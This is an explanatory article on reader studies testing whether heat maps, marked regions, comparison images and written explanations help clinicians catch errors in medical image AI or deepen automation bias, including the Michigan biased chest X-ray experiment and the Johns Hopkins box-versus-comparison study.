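# Do explanations help experts catch errors in medical image AI, or deepen automation bias?

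## What a reader study measures, and the kinds of explanation tested

Medical image AI takes in a scan, a tissue slide or a photograph and proposes an answer, such as a diagnosis or the position of a suspicious spot. A clinician normally makes the final decision. The models contain millions of numerical parameters that nobody can interpret directly, so developers often add an explanation, which is anything shown with the AI's advice that is meant to convey why the AI gave it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope that explanations will raise clinicians' "appropriate trust". The opposing worry is that they will deepen automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and discount evidence against it. Researchers test both possibilities in reader studies, experiments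 in which clinicians interpret a fixed set of images under different conditions and the correct answers are already known.

Suppose a radiologist is reading the chest X-ray of a patient with a cough. The AI reports pneumonia, but the lungs are clear. Next to its answer, the AI shows a copy of the X-ray with a red patch over the base of the right lung, the area that most influenced the answer. The radiologist may examine the patch closely, find only ordinary blood vessels, and reject the answer. Or the red may make those same vessels look like the faint shadow of an early infection.

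### Checking and persuading

Developers hope for the first outcome, and there is some precedent for it. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes how researchers inspected AI models that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays and found that many relied on irrelevant features. One was the marker showing that the image came from a portable machine. The marker lies outside the lungs, but it generally goes with a sicker patient, so it helped the models predict bad outcomes. If an explanation highlights the marker in red, a radiologist can see a reason to distrust the answer without knowing how neural networks work.

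Two review articles warn of the second outcome, though neither measures it. According to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, overlays of this kind often highlight surgical staples, pen marks or scanner artefacts, and they rarely distinguish what caused a prediction from what was only correlated with it. When the highlighted area matches clinical intuition, the clinician may infer reasoning that the model never followed. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* warns that clinicians may accept a wrong classification simply because an appealing graphic comes with it.

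Both expectations can be right, because an absurd explanation makes a wrong answer easy to catch, while a sensible-looking one makes it harder to catch than no explanation would. The effect therefore depends largely on how often the AI's mistakes come with visibly bad explanations, which developers seldom report. The developers of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, had clinicians review 100 of its overlays, and 95% at least partly matched the expected area of abnormality. But all 100 came from images the model had classified correctly. If its overlays look just as reasonable when it is wrong, inspecting them won't help a reader catch the error.

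Published findings are also mixed. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, found 53 studies on explanations or displays of uncertainty. Researchers reported better interpretability and accuracy in 38 of them. In 22, some of which were also among the 38, some formats added mental load or induced over-reliance.

### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map, also called a saliency map, is a coloured overlay like the one on the pneumonia case. Software computes it from the model's internal signals, and red usually means more influence on the answer. The overlay shows only roughly where the influential pixels are and does not trace the edge of a lesion.

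A marked region is a box or outline around the area the AI's advice is based on. Its edge is sharp, unlike that of a heat map, which fades out, so a reader can more easily judge that the mark is in the wrong place. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US Food and Drug Administration's guidance for makers of software that marks suspicious areas, lists a mark's size, shape, type of boundary and distance from the abnormality among the things that can affect how clinicians perform.

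A comparison image shows the reader a known case that the AI treats as similar to the new scan or as typical of its answer. The reader can judge whether the two images really look alike, which is a judgement clinicians make all the time. The comparison image does not necessarily show which part of the new scan affected the AI's answer.

A written explanation gives a rationale in ordinary language and is now usually generated by a language model. It can name a finding and connect it to a diagnosis, which no overlay can do. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises the concern that fluent, assured prose conveys more confidence than the answer deserves, but reports finding no study that had tested this directly.

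An explanation is faithful if it shows what drove the AI's answer. Any of the four kinds can be unfaithful but still plausible, meaning that a clinician would find the reason it gives acceptable.

### How a reader study works

The researchers first need the ground truth, the correct answer for every image. The FDA says it can come from a biopsy or laboratory test, a follow-up examination, or the judgement of a panel of clinicians, who should not also serve as readers in the study. A biopsy can show fairly reliably whether a patient has cancer. Many imaging questions have no such test, so researchers count the AI as wrong when it disagrees with a panel.

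*Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In the experiment, 51 high-school students judged 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis with and without AI. Scored against the labels in a public image repository, their accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two residents then regraded the images and called 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could explain. The model had learned from the repository's labels, so when it repeated an error in them, a student who followed it was marked correct. The panel's grades were not certain either, since its members agreed on the exact grade only slightly better than chance before they conferred. The students were not clinicians, but the scoring problem would be the same for any reader.

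Once the correct answers are fixed, the researchers decide which images each reader sees and under which condition. In a between-subject design, each reader works under only one condition. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) split 19 veterinary radiologists this way and gave them all the same 40 X-rays of dogs. Nobody sees an image twice, but with groups of nine or ten, a few unusually good readers in one group can create a difference that looks like an effect of the AI.

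A crossover design avoids this by putting every reader through both conditions, so that each serves as their own control. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers each read 30 prostate scans, half with AI and half without, then read the same scans four weeks later with the conditions swapped. The gap between sessions, called the washout period, is meant to let readers forget the images, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found washout periods from one week to six months, and four of the studies it covers did not report any measure against memory effects.

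The timing of the AI's advice also matters. In an AI-first study, the advice is on the screen from the start. In a reader-first study, the clinician commits to an answer, sees the advice, and may then revise. This lets researchers see whether the advice changes the answer, but the procedure itself alters behaviour. Fogliato and colleagues compared the two orders and found that radiologists who answered before seeing the advice agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The FDA also cautions that the second look gives readers extra time with the image, and that some may put less effort into the first reading because they know help is coming. An over-reliance figure from a reader-first study therefore may not apply to a clinic where the advice appears at once.

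There is also the plain fact that readers in an experiment know that no patient depends on their answer.

### Over-reliance, under-reliance and trust

Over-reliance means ending on the AI's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ending on a different answer when the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that final answers alone don't show whether the AI misled a reader or the reader would have made the same mistake without it. Researchers also need the reader's first judgement, made before seeing the AI's answer, to tell these cases apart. In the strict sense, automation bias occurs when wrong advice overturns a correct first judgement.

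For a yes-or-no question, the main combinations look like this:

| First judgement | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance, and automation bias in the strict sense |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance only |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reader rejected bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice corrected the reader |
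| Right | Right | Right | Agreement from the start |

In the second and last rows, the first judgement already agrees with the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that such cases can't show whether the reader relied on the advice.

The strict count usually gives a much smaller number than the loose one, but it also has weaknesses. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, after two weeks, with AI. They report an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all AI-assisted estimates, including those where the advice was good, so the rate among cases with wrong advice must be higher. However, some experts may have changed their estimates over the two weeks for reasons unrelated to the AI, which would inflate the rate.

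Trust is calibrated when it is high on the cases the AI gets right and low on the cases it gets wrong. Asking clinicians how far they trust a system is a poor way to measure this, because a single rating for the whole system cannot show whether they told the right answers from the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis observe that people can express high trust in a system merely because it tends to agree with them, and that people sometimes rely on a system they do not much trust. Self-report is still the most common method. Of the 57 studies in the review by Strong and colleagues that measured trust, 41 used self-report, 17 observed behaviour and 6 measured calibration (some used more than one method).

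Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, found that explanations generally improved clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence across 31 evaluations, most of them with fewer than 25 clinicians. Ratings would be expected to rise whether explanations help clinicians or only persuade them. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing participants the AI's prediction improved their accuracy, and adding an explanation then made them more confident but no more accurate. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, likewise found that heat maps and similar overlays were linked to better opinions among clinicians, but much less clearly to better decisions.

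### Why total accuracy can mislead

Suppose the AI is right on a share q of the cases. Readers score a, as a fraction correct, on the cases where it is right, and b on the cases where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is then

qa + (1 − q)b

Most deployed systems are right far more often than wrong, so readers' overall accuracy mostly reflects how they do on cases the AI gets right. An explanation can therefore raise overall accuracy while lowering accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong.

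An invented example shows how total accuracy can rise while readers catch fewer of the AI's errors. Out of 100 scans, the AI is right on 80 and wrong on 20, so q is 0.8. With bare advice, readers are correct on 85% of the scans the AI gets right and 50% of those it gets wrong, which is 68 plus 10, or 78 correct. With an explanation that makes the advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong, those rates become 95% and 30%, which is 76 plus 6, or 82 correct. Accuracy has gone up by four percentage points, and the explanation would look like a success in a study that reported only the total. But readers now catch 6 of the AI's 20 errors, down from 10.

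On a yes-or-no question, the same figures give a rough test of calibration. Readers given the advice alone followed the AI on 85% of the cases where it was right and 50% of those where it was wrong, a gap of 35 points. With the explanation, they followed it on 95% and 70%, a gap of 25 points. They became more accurate overall but worse at telling good advice from bad. The overall gain also depends on how often the AI is right. The explanation raised readers' accuracy by 10 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 20 when the AI was wrong, so it improves total accuracy only if the AI is right on more than two thirds of cases. At a hospital where the AI does worse than that, the same explanation would lower total accuracy.

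Real results can show a milder version of this pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. How often they overrode incorrect advice went from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference well within chance. The explanations improved performance, but the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

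Measuring b is harder than measuring a, because good systems make few mistakes. If an AI is right on 90% of 50 images, only five wrong answers remain, and 20 readers produce 100 readings of the same five images. Researchers who study reliance therefore often choose or invent cases to get more errors. Baltay and colleagues picked their images so that the AI was wrong on 15 of 50. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment in which the suggestions were wrong on 12 of 40. The FDA advises manufacturers against selecting cases by the software's performance, which is sensible because their studies are meant to estimate the benefit in normal use. A study of error-catching may have no practical alternative, but its overall result is a poor guide to what would happen in the clinic. Putting a realistic q into the formula may not fix this, because b itself may shift with the error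 rate. Readers who see an error in every third case have reason to grow wary, while those who see one in fifty may stop looking.

### Separating the explanation from the advice

Many studies compare clinicians working alone with clinicians who get both the AI's advice and an explanation. The FDA treats unaided reading as generally the most relevant control, and I agree when the question is whether a product helps at all. But this comparison can't show what the explanation contributed. Readers who do better with both may have improved just as much with the advice alone, and those who follow wrong advice might have followed it just as readily without a heat map. In the knee experiment, the students saw the AI's answer, its confidence score and a heat map on one panel, so any over-reliance they showed can only be attributed to the three together.

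The remedy is to add an arm in which readers get the same advice on the same images without an explanation. Comparing that arm with the explained one gives the effect of the explanation, and comparing it with unaided reading gives the effect of the advice. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* made the first comparison with 76 dermatologists. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas they caught and the share of harmless lesions they cleared, was 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with the prediction and an explanation. The explanation therefore appears to have raised balanced accuracy by about three points on average, although 20 of the dermatologists did worse with it. However, the average pools correct and incorrect predictions, so b could have fallen even with a gain of that size.

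## Heat maps and a deliberately biased chest X-ray model

Researchers testing whether explanations expose an AI's mistakes need many mistakes to study, and it helps to know what caused them. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan therefore built models with flaws they had chosen. They published the experiment, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, in the medical journal JAMA in December 2023.

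The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. They came from 13 US states and answered an online survey between April 2022 and January 2023, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors. Each read nine vignettes, short descriptions of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, that included symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinician then judged whether each of pneumonia, heart failure and COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting obstruction of the airways) was a cause.

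The first two vignettes provided a baseline without AI. The next six included an AI rating from 0 to 100 for each of the three diagnoses, and the last included advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the ratings and 231 to see the ratings alone. Many reader studies lack a group that sees AI advice without explanations.

Three of the six AI vignettes used a standard model and three used a biased one. The trial's registration, republished by Syfrah, describes three biases, and each clinician saw only one. One model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. The third did so for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each biased model rated the other two diagnoses as the standard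 model did, and nobody told the clinicians which kind of model they were seeing.

A heat map appeared whenever a rating was above 50. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows two examples. In the standard model's heat map, a yellow cloud covers the left lung of a patient who has pneumonia. In the biased model's, the colour covers the collarbones, chest bones and spine of a patient who does not. The team had trained the biased model to predict age and then presented its output as a pneumonia rating. Bone density falls with age, so the model relied on the skeleton. Because pneumonia is a lung infection, a clinician who saw the bones highlighted had good reason to ignore the rating. The registered hypothesis was that biased models would lower accuracy and that the heat maps would restore some of it.

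| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% (68.3 to 77.8) | |
| Standard model, rating only | 75.9% | +2.9 (+0.5 to +5.2) |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (+2.0 to +6.9) |
| Biased model, rating only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

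The biased ratings did far more harm than the standard ones did good, and the heat maps did not fix this. Clinicians who saw the maps lost about two points less, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the maps may have done nothing or may have undone more than half of the damage. It looks very unlikely that they undid all of it or did much extra harm themselves. The experiment is therefore evidence against the hope that explanations help experts catch errors, but it gives little support to the fear that they deepen automation bias. With the standard model the maps added 1.5 points, and there too the intervals with and without maps overlap heavily.

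According to The Hospitalist, the biased ratings reduced accuracy mainly by lowering the clinicians' specificity, the share of patients without a disease whom they correctly cleared of it. More false alarms were likely because every planted bias pushed a rating upwards. The experiment did not test a model biased towards missing disease, and its heat maps could not have helped clinicians catch that kind of error, because low ratings came without a heat map.

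The 11.3-point drop also doesn't measure the rate of over-reliance. Some people over 80 do have pneumonia, so a biased rating can be right by luck. The registration also defines accuracy over all three diagnoses, only one of which gets a biased rating. On that definition, accuracy on the biased diagnosis would have fallen by more than the average.

### How Grad-CAM builds a heat map

The Michigan team made its maps with Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last of these layers produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where its pattern is present. In the networks used in that paper, the grid was 14 by 14.

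Let A with indices k, i and j stand for the value of feature map k at row i and column j, and let yᶜ be the network's score for a class c, such as pneumonia, before the network converts it to a probability. Grad-CAM starts with the gradient of the score with respect to each of these values, which is how much the score would change if the value rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over all Z positions in the grid, which gives one weight for each feature map:

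αₖᶜ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂yᶜ/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

A large positive weight means that more of this pattern would raise the pneumonia score. The method multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds them up position by position, and replaces negative totals with zero:

Lᶜᵢⱼ = max(0, Σₖ αₖᶜ Aᵏᵢⱼ)

Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the X-ray by smoothing between neighbouring values, and colours it.

An invented case has only two feature maps and two places on the X-ray, the base of the lung and the collarbone. The first feature map responds to cloudy patches and has the value 4 at the lung base and 1 at the collarbone. The second responds to thinning bone and has the value 1 at the lung base and 5 at the collarbone. In a sound pneumonia model, the weights might be 0.5 and −0.3. The lung base then gets 2.0 − 0.3 = 1.7, while the collarbone gets 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which becomes zero, so only the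 lung base lights up. In a model that really predicts age, the weights might be 0.1 and 0.6. The lung base then gets 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0 and the collarbone gets 0.1 + 3.0 = 3.1, so the collarbone is brightest.

### Where, but not what or why

Summing the feature maps discards most of what a clinician would want to know. In the invented case, the reader sees a 3.1 at the collarbone but cannot tell that thinning bone produced it. A real network may add up a thousand feature maps this way. The method also sets negative totals to zero, which hides evidence against the diagnosis. Software commonly scales the colours to each map's own peak, so a bright patch need not mean strong evidence.

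If the map is red over the lung, the model may have responded to an infection, to a tube, or to the texture that one hospital's scanner leaves in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledged a version of this problem. Grad-CAM could find the cat in a photograph, but its coarse map didn't make clear why the network had called it a tiger cat.

Some causes have no specific location on the image, such as the filter in the Michigan experiment, which changes the whole X-ray and so leaves no correct spot to highlight. Even a cause that has a location may be invisible to the reader. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites earlier work in which models predicted patients' race from medical images where experts could see no sign of it, and other work in which MRI models for Alzheimer's disease exploited sex and race in a similar way. A heat map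 could highlight the exact location of such a signal, and the reader would still see ordinary tissue there.

Heat maps also have a mathematical limit in networks that average their final feature maps and feed the averages through a single linear layer. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) show in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that, before negative values are removed, the sum of the map over the whole image is proportional to the class score minus a constant. The map therefore shows how the score is distributed across the image and offers no independent check on that score. A network that is confidently wrong about pneumonia has detected strong pneumonia-like evidence somewhere in the image, usually in the chest.

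In the original Grad-CAM experiments, Selvaraju and colleagues looked at photographs that a network had misclassified and found that the heat maps made the mistakes seem reasonable. They considered this a strength, since it helps researchers understand failures. For a clinician deciding whether to accept an answer, it is more of a concern, because a map could make a wrong answer more convincing.

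Heat maps have nonetheless exposed real bias. The same researchers trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, but it scored only 82% on new pictures. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women, and after the researchers balanced the sexes, the score rose to 90%. But they already knew that the network did badly on new pictures, could look at as many maps as they liked, and needed only to find a pattern. A clinician has one map for one patient and must decide whether that particular answer is wrong.

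That difference is central to a well-known 2021 critique by Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, who called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. They argued that current methods were unlikely to deliver the trust, transparency and protection against bias that supporters promised for such decisions, and recommended validating the models thoroughly instead. Boris Babic and colleagues argued the same year, according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that an explanation constructed after the fact reveals little about the model's logic but leaves people feeling that they understand it better. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding".

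Both critiques predate the Michigan results, which are consistent with them. But the Michigan maps did show the flaw, at least in the published example, so a clinician could have caught it without knowing how the model worked internally.

### Are the maps faithful?

If heat maps often fail to show what drove the answer, clinicians would be right to ignore them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that a faithful heat-map method should pass. In one, they replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers, starting at the output and working back towards the input. This destroys the network's ability to classify images, so its heat maps should change. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise meaningless answers, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained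 network.

Grad-CAM passed both tests, but Guided Grad-CAM, a sharper-looking variant, failed. Its maps hardly changed as researchers randomized the network's learned weights, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. This weakens one of the original arguments that heat maps support appropriate trust. Selvaraju and colleagues had shown Guided Grad-CAM images from two networks to 54 crowd workers, who rated the more accurate network as more reliable. Both networks had also answered correctly on every picture in that comparison, so it could not show whether people catch errors.

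Adebayo and colleagues also warned against judging maps by eye. With some methods, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomised several blocks of the network, and a person could have mistaken the map for a sensible explanation.

The tests also have limits. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. One of the methods that had failed the original checks did pass on purpose-built tasks. Passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned, and such a map can still be badly wrong.

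Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested whether saliency maps highlight the same areas that radiologists do. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images to provide a human standard. Grad-CAM was generally the best of seven methods, but it was 26.6% worse than the human standard on overlap with the outlines and 29.4% worse on hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest point falls inside the outline. It did worst on lung lesions, but on two findings it overlapped with the outlines better than the human standard did.

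We can't tell from a low score here what went wrong. The network was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other support devices, yet the brightest point on the map fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Either the map was wrong about what the network used, or the map was right and the network was recognising devices from something else in the picture. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know which. The benchmark leaves out pneumonia, the diagnosis in Michigan's published examples, because doctors cannot diagnose it from an X-ray alone.

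Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained a brain tumour model so that its heat maps would stay consistent when the image was flipped or cropped. The brightest point then fell inside the tumour in 36% of cases, up from 27%. They also tested faithfulness, meaning how well the maps show what the model used, by removing or restoring parts of the image in the order the map ranked them and measuring how the model's output changed. One such measure improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The maps had moved closer to where a doctor would look, but they did not clearly become more faithful.

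The results of those removal tests can depend on how the highlighted parts are removed. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) applied the tests to a breast MRI model in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. When they blacked out the highlighted parts, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random map 0.355, where lower is better, so Grad-CAM looked barely more useful than the random map. When they instead stopped the model from processing those parts, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random map 0.512. Black patches are unlike anything in a real scan, and they probably disrupt the model wherever they fall. In the second, more reliable version, Grad-CAM was among the strongest methods. The model was right only 57% of the time, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate models.

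Heat maps from multimodal models, which take in images and text and answer in text, look considerably worse. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid one small patch of a chest X-ray at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted. In three versions of MedGemma, a medical multimodal model, the patches that affected the answer more tended to be highlighted slightly less. Another model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so it was hardly using the image, which left little for a map to explain. Grad-CAM on two conventional chest X-ray models did clearly better than chance at finding the abnormality, which suggests that the tests can recognise a good map. Even so, only about a fifth of one of those models' highlighting fell inside the radiologists' outlines.

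Grad-CAM has therefore held up better than many of its rivals. A clinician has the narrower concern of whether the map for a wrong answer looks different from the map for a right one. To test this, Chapagai and colleagues trained two chest X-ray models on images from one US hospital, then ran them there and at sites in California and Vietnam, collecting 303,768 decisions from each model. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms. For every flag, the researchers measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest rather than the rest of the image.

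At the training hospital, the heat map measure was no better than chance at telling right flags from wrong ones. For the conventional convolutional model, it scored 0.484, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. In Vietnam it reached 0.618, but much of the improvement came from which findings the model flagged there. The model's own confidence was a better but still weak guide, scoring between 0.61 and 0.69. Adding the heat map measure to a confidence-based detector set up at the training hospital never raised the detector's score by more than about 0.01, and in Vietnam it made the convolutional model's detector worse.

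Keeping only the more confident half of that model's flags in Vietnam cut the share that were false alarms from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps instead cut it only to 50%.

No clinicians took part, and a heat map's concentration on the chest is a crude substitute for what a radiologist would look for. Chapagai and colleagues count both lungs, the heart and the spine between them as chest, so a map like the one from Michigan's age model could score well while looking absurd to a doctor. Still, the maps for wrong flags were usually about as plausible as those for correct ones.

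### Why did the clinicians miss the flaw?

Poor maps are the least convincing reason that clinicians seemed to miss the model's bias. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations it considered obvious, with the model "completely focused" on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the condition. The team expected clinicians to notice and was surprised when they apparently didn't. Unfaithful maps would more likely have hidden the bias than shown it. The maps may still have been hard to read, because Grad-CAM blurs everything it shows and the ribs and collarbones lie over the lungs on a frontal X-ray. A generalist could have mistaken colour on the bones for colour on the chest in general.

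Lack of training is a more plausible explanation. In the university's account, Jabbour said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The participants were clinicians who make treatment decisions, and the researchers listed as a limitation that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. A radiologist would presumably notice sooner that the colour followed the skeleton. Participants also had little chance to learn from experience, because they saw only three vignettes from the standard model and three from the biased one. But no arm offered extra training in reading the heat maps, so the experiment can't show how much training would have helped.

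The study also cannot show whether the clinicians looked at the heat maps. Its registered outcomes are diagnostic accuracy, accuracy for each diagnosis, and choice of treatment, none of which records where participants looked or whether they could say what the map had highlighted. Participants in an online survey could easily read the model's score and ignore the heat map. If most did, the results would look much like the ones in the table.

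Some clinicians may have noticed the odd heat map and followed the rating anyway. Two of the planted biases resemble reasonable medical suspicions, since pneumonia is common in very old patients and heart failure is common in people with obesity. The case notes may therefore have seemed to support a high rating even though the X-ray did not. A clinician already inclined to agree with the rating could easily have dismissed a strange map as a display quirk.

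The published responses don't settle the matter. Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) titled their editorial in the same issue of JAMA *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, but that label does not explain why a visible warning failed to stop the clinicians. Suman Pal, a hospital physician at the University of New Mexico who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that more research should examine how to train clinicians to recognise the limits of AI. Jabbour put more weight on finding biased behaviour before a model is deployed, much as Ghassemi and colleagues had recommended. The study's conclusion, quoted by Miliard in *JAMA research*, is that commonly used image explanations "did not mitigate this harmful effect".

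"Did not mitigate" is slightly stronger than the evidence supports, because the interval extends to an improvement of 7.2 points. It is still a reasonable warning for practice, because the experiment was in one respect easier than clinical work. The researchers planted a flaw that they expected the heat maps to make obvious, whereas the false alarms that Chapagai and colleagues collected usually came with a map over the chest. Regulators who rely on clinicians to spot faulty reasoning in an explanation are relying on them to catch these less obvious errors. The result does not show that heat maps can never help, since the participants were not chosen for skill with images and a later mammography experiment favoured the maps.

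A fairly simple follow-up could narrow down the cause by asking each clinician, before they give a diagnosis, which part of the X-ray the map highlights and whether the disease could appear there. Clinicians who answer the first question wrongly are misreading the map. Better maps are unlikely to help those who answer both correctly and still accept the model's rating.

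## Marked regions against comparison images in chest X-rays and fetal ultrasound

Marked regions and comparison images could in principle do better than heat maps. Drew Prinster and Amama Mahmood, computer scientists at Johns Hopkins University, led an experiment comparing these two types of explanation, published in *Radiology* in November 2024. The 220 participants were US physicians, 132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine, and most were still in specialist training.

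Each physician diagnosed eight patients from a chest X-ray and a short history, with advice attributed to a program called ChestAId. Radiologists, not an AI, had written the advice for an earlier study, and three other radiologists prepared the explanations by hand. The website described ChestAId as a deep-learning tool that performed about as well as experts. Every physician received correct advice on six patients and wrong advice on two, and the two were chosen at random.

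### A box or a typical case

A local explanation gives the reason for one answer, which in this experiment was a box marking a region of the patient's own X-ray. A global explanation describes how the AI works in general. Physicians given this kind saw a comparison image, a typical example of the proposed diagnosis, next to the patient's X-ray, with text saying that the AI had found the two similar. For a 63-year-old man with a cough and pneumonia in the upper right lung, one group saw a box over that part of his lung and the other saw a different patient's X-ray showing pneumonia. Each physician saw only one kind of explanation throughout.

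The advice also included a confidence figure, picked at random between 65% and 94%, and the researchers matched the explanation to it. They used a tightly fitted box or a classic comparison image when the figure was 80% or above, and a looser box or a more subtle example when it was lower.

The physicians opened the X-ray first and called up the advice when they were ready. They could then accept, edit or reject it. They did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so the experiment cannot measure automation bias in the strict sense.

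| Advice | Accuracy with a marked region (local) | Accuracy with a comparison image (global) | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% (541 of 583 readings) | 85.3% (617 of 723) | +7.5 |
| Wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) | −2.5 |

The advantage of boxes on correct advice is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but the disadvantage on wrong advice could easily be (p = 0.39). For wrong advice, a rough calculation from the counts, which treats every reading as independent, gives a 95% interval from about 11 points worse with boxes to 6 points better. Physicians with boxes did better on four of the eight X-rays with wrong advice, and those with comparison images did better on the other four. The researchers warn that they may have had too few readings of wrong advice to detect a difference.

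When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians gave a wrong diagnosis in about three quarters of readings with either type of explanation. Not all of these errors were over-reliance, because a physician who rejected the AI's answer and then gave a different wrong one also counted as inaccurate.

About half of the gain on correct advice came from two X-rays. One showed a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with a box and 46% with a comparison image. The other showed a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, and 97% diagnosed it correctly with a box and 80% with a comparison image. On the other six X-rays, the gap was just under four points. Both abnormalities are easy to overlook, and an image of another patient's broken rib does not show which rib to inspect. The boxes may therefore have helped mainly by pointing to the abnormality, which would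 help even a reader with no interest in the AI's reasoning.

### Radiologists and other physicians

When the AI's advice was correct, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with comparison images only if the AI's stated confidence was high. In the researchers' model, their odds of a correct diagnosis were then about five times as high with boxes. Radiologists did detectably better with boxes only when the stated confidence was low, and their odds were then about three times as high.

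The researchers suggest that a box shown with high confidence especially sways non-radiologists, while radiologists are especially sceptical of a comparison image shown with low confidence. This is plausible, but the study design can't separate the effect of the confidence figure from that of the explanation's quality. A radiologist who saw "70%" under a comparison image also saw a less typical example, and may have objected to the picture rather than the number.

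Radiologists were also better at sensing when the advice was wrong. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated correct advice about 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with 0.4 points for the other physicians. The kind of explanation had no detectable effect on how useful either group found the advice, or on how confident physicians were in their diagnoses. It did affect their accuracy, but a hospital that chose between the two displays by asking its doctors would probably miss that difference.

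### What the boxes gain overall

In the formula for total accuracy, qa + (1 − q)b, boxes raise a by 7.5 points and lower b by 2.5. They therefore win overall when

7.5q > 2.5(1 − q)

which is true whenever q, the share of cases the AI gets right, is above 0.25. Hardly any hospital would install a system that fell below that. If the true loss on wrong advice were as large as 11 points, the threshold would rise to just under 60%, still below what most buyers would expect.

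If an AI is right on 900 of 1,000 X-rays, then at the rates in the experiment, physicians would correctly diagnose 835 of those 900 with boxes and 768 with comparison images. Of the 100 the AI gets wrong, they would correctly diagnose about 24 with boxes and 26 with comparison images. Boxes would give 65 more correct diagnoses in total, but physicians would miss two or three AI errors that comparison images might have helped them catch.

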